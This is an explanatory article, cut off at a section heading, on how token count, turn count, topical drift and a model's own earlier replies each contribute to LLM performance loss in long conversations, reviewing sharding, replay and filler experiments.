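# Separating token count, turn count and topic drift as causes of conversational degradation

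## What degrades in a long conversation, and why its causes are hard to separate

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer messages. They often do worse late in a conversation than when a user gives them the same task in a single message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found an average performance loss of 39% on tasks that a user reveals over several messages. The same team still found a loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

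A long conversation contains more text and more messages than a new one, it has often drifted from its first topic, and the model wrote most of the text. Any of these differences could degrade the model's responses, and in ordinary use they nearly always grow together.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

Between messages, the model retains nothing of the conversation. The software around it stores the messages, and for every new reply it joins them all into one token sequence and gives the model the whole sequence again. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, explains that a template converts the list of messages into a single text and inserts control tokens that mark who wrote each one. Without these tokens, nothing in the input would distinguish a conversation from an ordinary document.

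Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different chat formats. The Mistral format encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the Zephyr format puts a speaker label before every message. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

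A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a turn boundary is the point where one message ends and the next begins. Tokens in the input mark this boundary, so an experimenter can insert or remove it.

Commercial services work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless, meaning that by default the developer sends the full history with each request. In the guide's example, the input grows from 12 tokens for an opening greeting to 30 once a one-word reply and a question are added. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Even when OpenAI stores the history on its servers, it bills all the earlier tokens as input again at each step.

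Statelessness helps experimenters because the conversation history they send need not be genuine. Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so a researcher can give a model a ten-turn conversation that never took place, or a real one with a single reply altered.

Reasoning models add a complication because they write out working before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, as of mid-2026 the company's interface removed this working from earlier turns, except while the model was in the middle of using a tool, so the model's "own replies" in such a context are only the visible ones. OpenAI, by contrast, tells developers who manage the history themselves to send the reasoning items back with it.

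### Four things an experimenter can change

Token count is the number of tokens in the model's input when it writes the scored answer. An experimenter can raise it without adding messages by pasting text into an existing one. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall fall as token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

Turn count is the number of turns up to and including the scored one. An experimenter can change it by splitting the same text into more messages or by merging messages. The extreme form of merging is flattening, which rewrites a whole conversation as one user message.

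Topical distance is how far the subject of the earlier conversation is from that of the scored question. To vary it, the experimenter swaps one earlier conversation for another with the same number of turns and tokens, such as a talk about tax law for one about cooking. Topical distance has no natural unit, and most designs compare related with unrelated material. A finer measure is the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of long single prompts, averaged such similarities over five embedding models.

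The model's earlier replies stay in the context and are part of the input at every later turn. An experimenter can keep the user's messages and replace the replies with a placeholder, correct answers or deliberate mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a reply can do harm. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data into few dimensions, and three turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried a distance setting from its UMAP code into the new program, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in the context, the model wrote the program correctly.

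The 39% loss also involves how the task was disclosed. In those experiments, the model lacked some of the facts it needed until the last message, which is not true of every long conversation.

### Why logs cannot tell them apart

Suppose that every user message has 60 tokens and every reply 300, and ignore the few role tokens. Before the model writes its *n*th reply, the context holds *n* user messages and *n* − 1 replies:

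*T* = 60*n* + 300(*n* − 1) = 360*n* − 300

| Turn | User tokens | Own-reply tokens | Total | Share of own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| 2 | 120 | 300 | 420 | 71% |
| 5 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 80% |
| 10 | 600 | 2,700 | 3,300 | 82% |

Suppose each turn adds exactly 360 tokens, and the amount of text the model wrote is also an exact function of turn count. Suppose too that the score falls by 3.6 points per turn. A researcher could fit the usual regression, score = *a* + *bT* + *cn*, to separate the effect of token count (*T*) from that of turn count (*n*). But the slope per turn is 360*b* + *c*, and the data can determine only that sum, however many conversations of this kind are collected. A loss of one point per hundred tokens with no effect of turns fits perfectly, as does a loss of 3.6 points per turn with no effect of tokens, or any combination with the same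 total.

Real messages vary in length, so token count and turn count are less tightly linked than in the example, but the example is still realistic. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists average lengths for several chat collections: 70 tokens per user message and 216 per reply in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 94 and 348 in ShareGPT, and 135 and 1,115 in its own collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations. At the ShareChat averages, the context before the tenth reply would hold about 11,400 tokens, 88% of them from the model. Huang and colleagues plotted context length in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It rose linearly with each round when they kept everything, and stayed roughly constant when they replaced each reply with a placeholder.

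A regression could use the remaining variation to separate the causes only if message length varied for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and it rarely does. A user who pastes in 5,000 tokens has usually added a document and made a harder request. Long conversations are also rare and atypical. Conversations average 4.62 turns in *ShareChat* and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and some users reach turn 10 because the first nine answers failed.

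Curves of score against turn number have the same problems. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. By the second question, the context had gained tokens, a turn and a reply, and the question had changed. Later scores also come from fewer conversations, with 238 at the first question and 40 by the sixth. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) removes the change of question by asking the same yes/no questions at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. But it defines length as the number of turns, so the token count still rises with the number of turns.

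A flat curve is also hard to interpret. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found no meaningful relationship between turn count and score. Its conversations were short compared with what current models can take in, and people had checked the earlier replies and kept them free of errors. Either fact might explain the result. *TurnWise* (2026) stops at eight user turns so that differences in long-context ability don't affect its results. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the growth in tokens without removing it.

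### A lower average or a less dependable model

"Worse" can mean two things. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so ten runs of the same conversation produce ten different answers. Laban and colleagues use this spread to define three measures. Take one instruction, run it *N* times and score each run from 0 to 100:

- Average performance is the mean of the *N* scores.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, an estimate of how well the model does in its best runs.
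- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones.

The table gives invented scores for ten runs of one instruction, first as a single message and then with two possible outcomes late in a conversation.

| Condition | Ten scores in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
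| Late, scattered | 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Late, lower throughout | 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 70, 70 | 60 | 70 | 20 |

The average falls from 90 to 60 in both late conditions. In the condition with scattered scores, aptitude is unchanged. The model can still do the task perfectly but often fails to, so a second attempt has a fair chance of success. In the condition where all the scores are lower, trying again gains little. Researchers cannot distinguish the two conditions if they run each instruction only once.

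The percentile measures are coarse for pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six tasks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of ten runs, the instruction's aptitude and unreliability are both 100. The success rate could drop from 80% to 20% without changing either score, so the average has to be reported too.

### Changing one factor at a time

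An ablation changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and compares scores on the same items. Using the same items matters because differences in difficulty between tasks are far larger than the effects of most conditions. It also helps prevent a longer input from making the task itself harder. Chroma cites Graphwalks, where a model has to search a graph written out in the prompt, so a longer prompt means a larger graph that is harder to search. In its own tests, Chroma kept the question and the sentence that answers it the same, and varied only the amount of text around them.

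Holding the rest fixed is hard because the formula for *T* leaves little freedom. Reaching 3,300 tokens in five turns rather than ten, with user messages still at 60 tokens, requires replies of 750 tokens instead of 300. Deleting the replies at turn 10 also removes 2,700 tokens. Flattening preserves every word, but it puts the model's replies inside a user message, so turn count and apparent authorship change together.

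Some experiments partly separate these causes. *MT-PingEval* (2026) has two models cooperate in a game where each holds private information. It fixes their token budget and varies the number of turns they can spread it over, though both are upper limits that the models may not reach. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) joined the three turns of a programming task into one long prompt. Scores were lower than on the original short prompt but substantially higher than in the three-turn conversation. The longer instruction therefore accounts for part of the loss, and the rest could come from the turn boundaries, the model's earlier code, or both.

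A second control can sometimes separate such a pair. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations with the same user messages but replaced each earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". This removed what the model had said but also shortened the context, so for a subset of conversations they added a version that repeated the word to match the original reply's length. The short and long placeholders had nearly identical effects, so the lost length is an unlikely explanation for the change in score.

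Even a clean ablation measures a factor's effect at only one setting of the other factors. If old replies do harm only in long contexts, an ablation on short contexts will show no effect.

### What each cause would call for

If token count causes the degradation, the remedy is to shorten the context, whatever it contains. For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which the server summarizes the earlier parts. If turn boundaries cause the degradation, the remedy would be fewer, fuller messages, and an application could merge a user's messages before the model receives them. If unrelated material causes it, starting a new chat for each topic should be enough, and a long conversation on one subject would be safe. If the model's own replies cause it, the remedy would be to delete or summarize those replies while keeping everything the user wrote.

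Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. This reduces tokens and turns, drops old topics and discards old replies at the same time, so it is good advice for almost any cause of degradation, but it cannot show which cause was responsible. Compaction also changes several factors at once.

The broad remedies have drawbacks, so a developer would want the narrowest one that works. Deleting replies is harmless when a message stands on its own, as 36.4% of the later user messages did in the real conversations that Huang and colleagues classified. It fails when the user refers back to a reply. In one of their examples, a user asks the model for references and then writes that the second one is not working. If the list of references is no longer in the context, the model cannot identify which one the user means.

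## Splitting one task across turns: the sharding experiments

Laban and colleagues measured their 39% loss by cutting complete instructions into pieces, called shards, and giving a model one shard per message. A sharded conversation contains the same facts and has the same correct answer as the original instruction, so one scoring program can grade both. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and other teams have since reused its data and method.

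### From one instruction to a conversation

Laban and colleagues illustrate sharding with a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to reach 60? He loses eight an hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. In the sharded version, the user reveals the following, one piece at a time:

1. The user wants to know how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
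2. Jay's opponent is his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He is aiming for 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always contains the general request. The others add one detail each and make sense in any order. In this example, the second shard is irrelevant to the calculation, while the fifth changes the answer. A model that answers after the fourth shard can only divide 60 by 20 and get three hours, which is correct given what the user has said so far but wrong for the whole problem.

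The researchers used GPT-4o to generate the shards, then tested each candidate instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with the shards joined in one message, and ten times with the joined shards in shuffled order. They discarded an instruction if either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score, and two of them reviewed the rest by hand. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries of about 20 documents with citations.

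In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best, rewords it and sends it. It may reveal at most one shard per turn, and its prompt describes a lazy user who volunteers little and asks no questions. The model under test is not told that more information is coming.

After each reply, another GPT-4o-mini prompt sorts the reply into one of seven categories, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. If it is an answer attempt, a further prompt extracts the answer, such as a number or a block of code, so that the surrounding explanation does not interfere with the grading. The task's scoring program then grades the answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The researchers manually checked simulated conversations and judged about 98% of them valid, so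 simulator mistakes are far too rare to explain the loss.

A conversation's score is the score of its best attempt. This favors sharded conversations, because a model can have five chances at a task split into five shards but only one when the task comes in a single message. Successful conversations also stop early while failed ones run to the end, so within these conversations success would decline with length even if length did no harm.

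### Five ways to deliver the same facts

Laban and colleagues use the shards in five conditions:

- FULL gives the model the original instruction in one message.
- CONCAT also uses one message, but lists the shards as bullet points.
- SHARDED reveals the shards over several turns, as described above.
- RECAP takes a finished SHARDED conversation and adds one more user message. It tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restates everything the user has said and asks for another try.
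- SNOWBALL also reveals one new shard per turn, but the user repeats all the earlier ones each time.

Each pair of conditions holds something different fixed.

| Comparison | The same in both | Different |
|---|---|---|
| FULL and CONCAT | One turn, all facts at once, no earlier replies | Wording and layout |
| CONCAT and SHARDED | The facts and roughly their wording | Disclosure, turns, tokens, own replies, number of attempts |
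| SHARDED and RECAP | The conversation up to the added message | One more turn and attempt, restated facts, notice of error |
| CONCAT and RECAP | All facts in the final message | The conversation before it, details of wording, notice of error |
| SHARDED and SNOWBALL | The schedule on which new facts arrive | Repetition of old facts, hence more tokens and different replies |

Only the comparison of FULL with CONCAT comes close to changing one factor. It tests whether the rewording of the instruction did any damage.

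### The size of the loss

The main experiment ran FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED on 15 models, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in total. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the loss in SHARDED. The CONCAT and FULL scores are close partly by design. To rule out wording as a cause, the 80% filter had already removed instructions that suffered from rewording.

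SHARDED scores averaged 61% of FULL scores, a 39% loss. The loss ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo-2-13B, a small open model. The strongest models also did worse, with GPT-4.1 losing 38%, as did the two reasoning models, o3 (36%) and DeepSeek-R1 (39%). The task mattered more, as GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions but from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

Most of the change was in reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, did not fix this. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability in FULL was 2.8 for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but in SHARDED it was still about 30 for both. Even at zero temperature, small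 numerical differences in the hardware can change a token, and one changed word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The early replies often contain guesses. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before naming any pastries. The model invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and computes their calories. Over the next turns, it mixes the user's real cinnamon rolls and blueberry muffins with the invented items. Its last answer is 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins, while the correct total is 85,000.

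On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Correct programs from SHARDED conversations were 27% longer than those from FULL, which suggests that they retained code from earlier attempts. Both findings are correlations. A model that waits also has more facts when it first answers, and the instructions that prompt an early guess may differ from those that prompt a question.

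### What changes along with the number of turns

CONCAT gives the model the snowball problem in one message of about 60 tokens, while SHARDED spreads it over up to five turns. If SHARDED takes all five turns and each reply has 300 tokens, the context before the last answer also holds 1,200 tokens of the model's own text. The detail about melting may not appear until the fifth message.

CONCAT and SHARDED therefore differ in turn count, token count, the presence of the model's own replies, and how the task information is disclosed. Of the causes that grow together in ordinary conversations, only topical distance stays fixed, because every message concerns the same task. The 39% is the joint effect of these differences, and quoting it as the effect of turn count would be a mistake.

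How much the user has disclosed so far is easy to overlook as a factor because the last necessary fact tends to arrive near the end, so early turns also tend to be incomplete. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) partly separates turn position from missing information in a benchmark of 423 sharded conversations, with each turn labelled as answerable or not. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user supplies everything necessary early on, and the later turns add nothing essential. The benchmark concerns a model's internal signals of missing information rather than its success at the task, but an experimenter could use the same design to compare late turns that still lack a necessary fact with late turns that lack none.

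Deciding when a task is complete took some work. Eight annotators found that the benchmark's lists of necessary facts included details that only confirmed what a model would assume anyway. The mention of Jay's sister in the snowball problem is a similar detail, since a model doesn't need it.

### Two messages are enough

To vary the amount of splitting, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards to make seven more versions of each instruction, with one to seven shards. The problem stayed the same in all eight versions.

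| Model | Measure | 1 shard | 2 shards | 8 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aptitude | 100 | 87 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | Unreliability | 19 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Aptitude | 90 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Unreliability | 32 | 45 | 56 |

Most of the loss in aptitude appears as soon as the task is split into two messages. The researchers conclude that finer splitting makes no major difference and that only giving the whole task in one message restores reliability. Their GPT-4o figures support a slightly weaker claim, since the first split added 30 points of unreliability and further splitting added another 22.

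A two-shard conversation has only one earlier reply in its context, so a long context can hardly cause the drop. Token counts were modest in the main experiment too, where every task fitted within 20,000 tokens and all except the summaries typically fitted within 8,000. The drop at two shards also counts against the idea that each extra turn does a little harm, because most of that harm should then appear after the second turn. Splitting the task in two does, however, make the model write a reply with part of the task missing.

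The test covers only two models, and its eight-shard instructions are more complex than the average one, which has three to five shards. Withholding half of an eight-shard instruction leaves out a lot, so simpler tasks might show a smaller drop at two messages and a steadier decline afterward. The scoring also allows a model up to eight attempts when the instruction is split into eight shards but only two when it is split into two, which could hide part of any further decline.

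### A task that survives splitting

Laban and colleagues also sharded a translation task, where the loss did not appear. They took 30 German documents of ten sentences each and revealed two sentences per turn. At every turn, the model had to translate into English all the sentences it had received so far. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

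| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 38.5 | 40.9 |

The translation conversations had five turns and accumulated text and replies much as the others did, so turn boundaries, extra tokens and earlier replies are not enough on their own to produce a loss at this length. In translation, a new sentence rarely changes the correct translation of the earlier ones, so the model can keep its previous reply and add to it. In the snowball problem, adding the melting rate makes the previous answer wrong.

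The comparison cannot separate the effect of disclosure from that of the replies' content, because both change between the tasks. In translation, the model always has the facts it needs for the current sentences, and its replies remain usable. BLEU is also a crude measure because it mostly rewards sentence-level matches, so it could miss a model losing track of a name or pronoun across the document.

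### What a full restatement recovers

RECAP comes closer to separating late disclosure from the harm done by the earlier conversation. By the time the model gives its last answer, the last user message contains all the facts, as in CONCAT, but the whole sharded conversation precedes it. The gap between CONCAT and SHARDED then splits into two parts:

CONCAT − SHARDED = (RECAP − SHARDED) + (CONCAT − RECAP)

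The first part on the right is what the model regains from the restatement, and the second is what it still loses even though the last message it receives is complete. Laban and colleagues report RECAP and SNOWBALL scores for two models, averaged over tasks involving Python functions, database queries, tool calls and arithmetic.

| Model | CONCAT | RECAP | SNOWBALL | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
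| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 76.6 | 65.3 | 59.1 |

About half of the gap remains in each model. GPT-4o-mini regains 16.1 of the 34.0 points and still loses 17.9 (53%). GPT-4o regains 17.5 of 31.8 points and still loses 14.3 (45%).

The split is approximate, and its errors do not all bias it in the same direction. RECAP gives the model one more attempt and scores the conversation by its best attempt, so its score cannot fall below SHARDED's, whatever the added message contains. This inflates the regained part. The added message also tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, which may help it drop a bad answer, or confuse it if it had never given one.

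Differences in wording could inflate the other part, because RECAP repeats the simulated user's paraphrases, including any errors in them, while CONCAT uses the edited shards. This effect should be small, since about 96% of user messages in the manual check revealed exactly one full shard.

SNOWBALL gives the model no extra attempt and no notice of error. Its last message also contains every fact, yet 66% of the gap remained for GPT-4o-mini and about 80% for GPT-4o. SNOWBALL uses new conversations with different early replies, so the two conditions are not strictly comparable, but the figure of one half looks closer to a minimum than a midpoint.

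Problem difficulty cannot explain why RECAP rescued so few of the failed conversations. GPT-4o-mini failed in 49.6% of its SHARDED conversations, and RECAP rescued 16.1 percentage points of these, or about 32% of the failures. On CONCAT it failed in only 15.6% of runs. Even if all of those failures fell on problems from the failed SHARDED conversations, a fresh CONCAT message would still have solved at least 68% of those problems. For GPT-4o, RECAP rescued 43% of the failures, and CONCAT would have solved at least 77%. Something in the earlier conversation probably explains the weak recovery, unless the notice of error was itself very harmful.

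RECAP cannot isolate the cause, because the earlier conversation contains turn boundaries, tokens and replies together. The two-message and translation results suggest that the replies are the most likely cause. Replayed histories test this more directly, because an experimenter edits the replies and keeps the user's messages unchanged.

### Does the model misjudge what the user wants?

A rival account comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models remain able to do the tasks but work on the wrong one, because they misjudge what the user intends. Their starting point is a formula for the probability that a model gives response *R* after conversation *C*:

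P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

The sum runs over the possible intentions *I*. The first factor is how likely the model is to give that response if the user has intention *I*. The second is how much weight the conversation leads the model to put on that intention. Even a model that excels at the task will fail if it puts most of the weight on the wrong intention.

Suppose the model answers that Jay needs three hours, and the user replies only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user wants the answer redone, but a model may take the lack of an objection as approval and merely comment on the melting as a further detail. Liu and colleagues think such misreadings are common because models learn to serve an average user and lack information about how a particular user expresses disagreement.

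In the early turns, the user's short messages leave out information, and no larger or better-trained model can recover what is not in the context. The strongest form of the account is therefore true of those turns, but not of the last one. By then SHARDED has supplied every fact, and CONCAT shows that the same facts are enough when they arrive together. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the model usually has the facts but fails to see how to apply them.

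They also cite a relative loss of about 60%, but the loss was 39%, and 60% is roughly the share of the FULL score that the models kept. They read the fact that the loss hardly varies between models as a sign of a shared picture of the average user, but any cause that the models have in common would produce a similar loss across them.

Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the model under test then answers. The table gives averages over the same four tasks as the RECAP results.

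| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2, the FULL figure is the mean of its four task scores. Liu and colleagues print an average of 92.7, which does not match them.)

The mediator recovers 55 to 65% of the gap. Almost any account would predict this, because the mediator gives the model under test a reconstruction of CONCAT. It gathers the facts in one place, removes the turn boundaries, shortens the context and removes the model's earlier replies. One of its automatically generated rules is to use only facts from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

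In two more informative controls on GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation gave an average of 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, gave 56.5. Both are barely above the SHARDED score of 53.6. Forgetting facts is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, which fits the limited success of SNOWBALL. But a summary can carry the model's wrong assumptions along with the user's facts, so these controls do not distinguish between misreading the user and relying too much on old answers.

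RECAP is evidence that misread intentions are not the whole explanation. Half the gap remains even though the last message states the task in full and says that the earlier answers were wrong, which leaves little to misread. Laban and colleagues also warned GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask for clarification, but its SHARDED average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

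One weakness of the simulation is that the simulated user rarely corrects anything, whereas a real person who saw four invented pastries would probably object. Some of the loss may come from this lack of correction. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users change their minds and do not always supply every fact by the end. Experiments with simulated users alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

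Training appears able to close the gap on this benchmark, contrary to the claim that it cannot. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the SHARDED accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned from example replies to hold off answering in the early turns, and it learned its final answers from its own behavior when given the whole task in a single message. Accuracy still reached 70.1% when the model, rather than GPT-4o-mini, wrote the example replies. Waiting keeps wrong answers out of the model's context, but the training also changed the final turn, so the gain does not show how much those wrong answers had lowered accuracy.

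### Results on newer models

The 15 models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. The later retest on models from GPT-5 onward found a loss of 33%, with most of the improvement in programming. The Decoder reports that some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python task. In a post that Doolpa (2026) quotes, Laban called the gains modest and also attributed them mostly to Python.

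The real improvement may be smaller than the six points between 39% and 33%. The Decoder describes the retest as a comparison of SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the 39% figure comes from comparing SHARDED with FULL. The older models lost about 36% relative to CONCAT (1 − 0.61/0.951).

The newer models that Liu and colleagues tested had mixed results. DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons before it answers, fell from 98.3 to 78.4 on Python functions, a 20% loss consistent with the retest. GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2 to 39.4, a 53% loss, while the much older GPT-4o-mini lost 31%. Liu and colleagues class GPT-5.2 as a standard model rather than a reasoning one, so they may have run it with little or no reasoning. That might explain its score on code, although reasoning did not prevent losses in o3 or DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

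The shards also came in a fixed logical order, so a confusing sequence of facts cannot explain these losses. On database queries, both newer models still lost about half of their FULL score. On tool calls, GPT-5.2 fell from 90.2 to 35.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 92.2 to 42.3.

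## Adding tokens without adding turns

Most of the sharded conversations were too short for token count alone to explain their losses, but token count could matter in longer ones. To test its effect separately, experimenters usually paste extra text, called filler or padding, into the message that contains the problem.

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) found that padding the input without adding turns could degrade reasoning even in short contexts. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) showed that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. Padding usually moves the information the model needs, so a drop in score can come from the new position as well as from the added length.

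### What filler changes besides length

A padded input contains a question and the evidence the model needs to answer it. Filler can go between the start of the input and the evidence, between the evidence and the question, or between the question and the answer. No experiment can add tokens without widening at least one of these gaps.

Adding filler between the evidence and the question imitates a chat in which a much later question depends on a fact from the first message. The evidence stays at the start, where models find it easily, but is farther from the question. Adding filler before the evidence keeps the evidence next to the question and moves both away from the start.

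Filler after the question can improve the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0% when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, stood between the question and the answer. The model already has the question in its context when it processes the filler, and apparently does part of the calculation then. The same filler placed before the question gave no gain. An experimenter who pads after the question could therefore miss a real loss in accuracy from the added tokens, because the gain would offset it.

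The kind of filler also matters.

| Filler | Example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prose | Essays, plays | Adds another topic and may draw some attention |
| Whitespace | Thousands of spaces | Looks unlike ordinary text |
| Artificial text | Random words, one repeated sentence | Looks unnatural, but gives the model something harmless to read |
| Masked tokens | Any text that the model cannot attend to | Leaves a long jump in position numbers |
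| Competing filler | Statements that resemble or contradict the evidence | Can make the correct answer ambiguous |

Unrelated prose, whitespace and artificial text are neutral filler because they neither help answer the question nor resemble the evidence. Masking instead stops the model from attending to the filler but keeps the positions it occupied, so the evidence may be 30,000 positions from the question with nothing the model can read in between.

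### Losses despite accurate recall

A model may fail on a long input because it cannot find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these failures. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. Their main tests used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on four tasks:

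- VarSum gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. The evidence here even included worked reasoning steps.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions.

To check retrieval, they asked the model, in a separate run, to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% without the filler to 39.0% with it.

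The check was less conclusive for Mistral on MMLU, where perfect recitations fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens. The results at 15,000 tokens are stronger evidence, because no model's recitation score had dropped by more than 8.2 points on any task, while accuracy had dropped by between 9 and 60 points.

Recitation also shows only that a model can copy the evidence when prompted to, and the model may still overlook it when prompted only for an answer. In one of the paper's examples, though, the model recited the evidence but failed to use it. The problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated these facts and concluded that x2 was 100, then wrote that it had no value for x2.

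### Whitespace, masking and distance

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. They also put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler between the evidence and the question. The table gives the losses at 30,000 filler tokens, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked between |
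|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Keeping the evidence next to the question reduced the loss in seven of the eight rows, often by a lot, so distance accounts for part of the harm. But losses of 7 to 20 points remained. Masking lowered scores by at least 7.9 points in every case. Even a 7.9-point loss is large for Mistral on HumanEval, where it solved only 34.8% of the problems without filler. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can hurt a model's performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction.

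Each experiment ran once, and some of the numbers are noisy. Mistral's GSM8K score without any filler varies from 64.2 to 70.6 across tables. Llama lost 70 points on VarSum with 26,250 masked tokens but 50 points with 30,000. The losses are too large and consistent for chance to explain them all, but chance could explain a difference of a few points between two kinds of filler.

Du and colleagues also tested whitespace on three commercial models, which mostly lost less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every VarSum problem with 30,000 spaces. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. The exception was Claude, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of Claude's answers were probably refusals or in the wrong format, and the drop is weak evidence about its reasoning.

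One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The fresh prompt is shorter and also removes any distraction from the essays, so either or both could explain the gain.

### How near-copies take attention from the evidence

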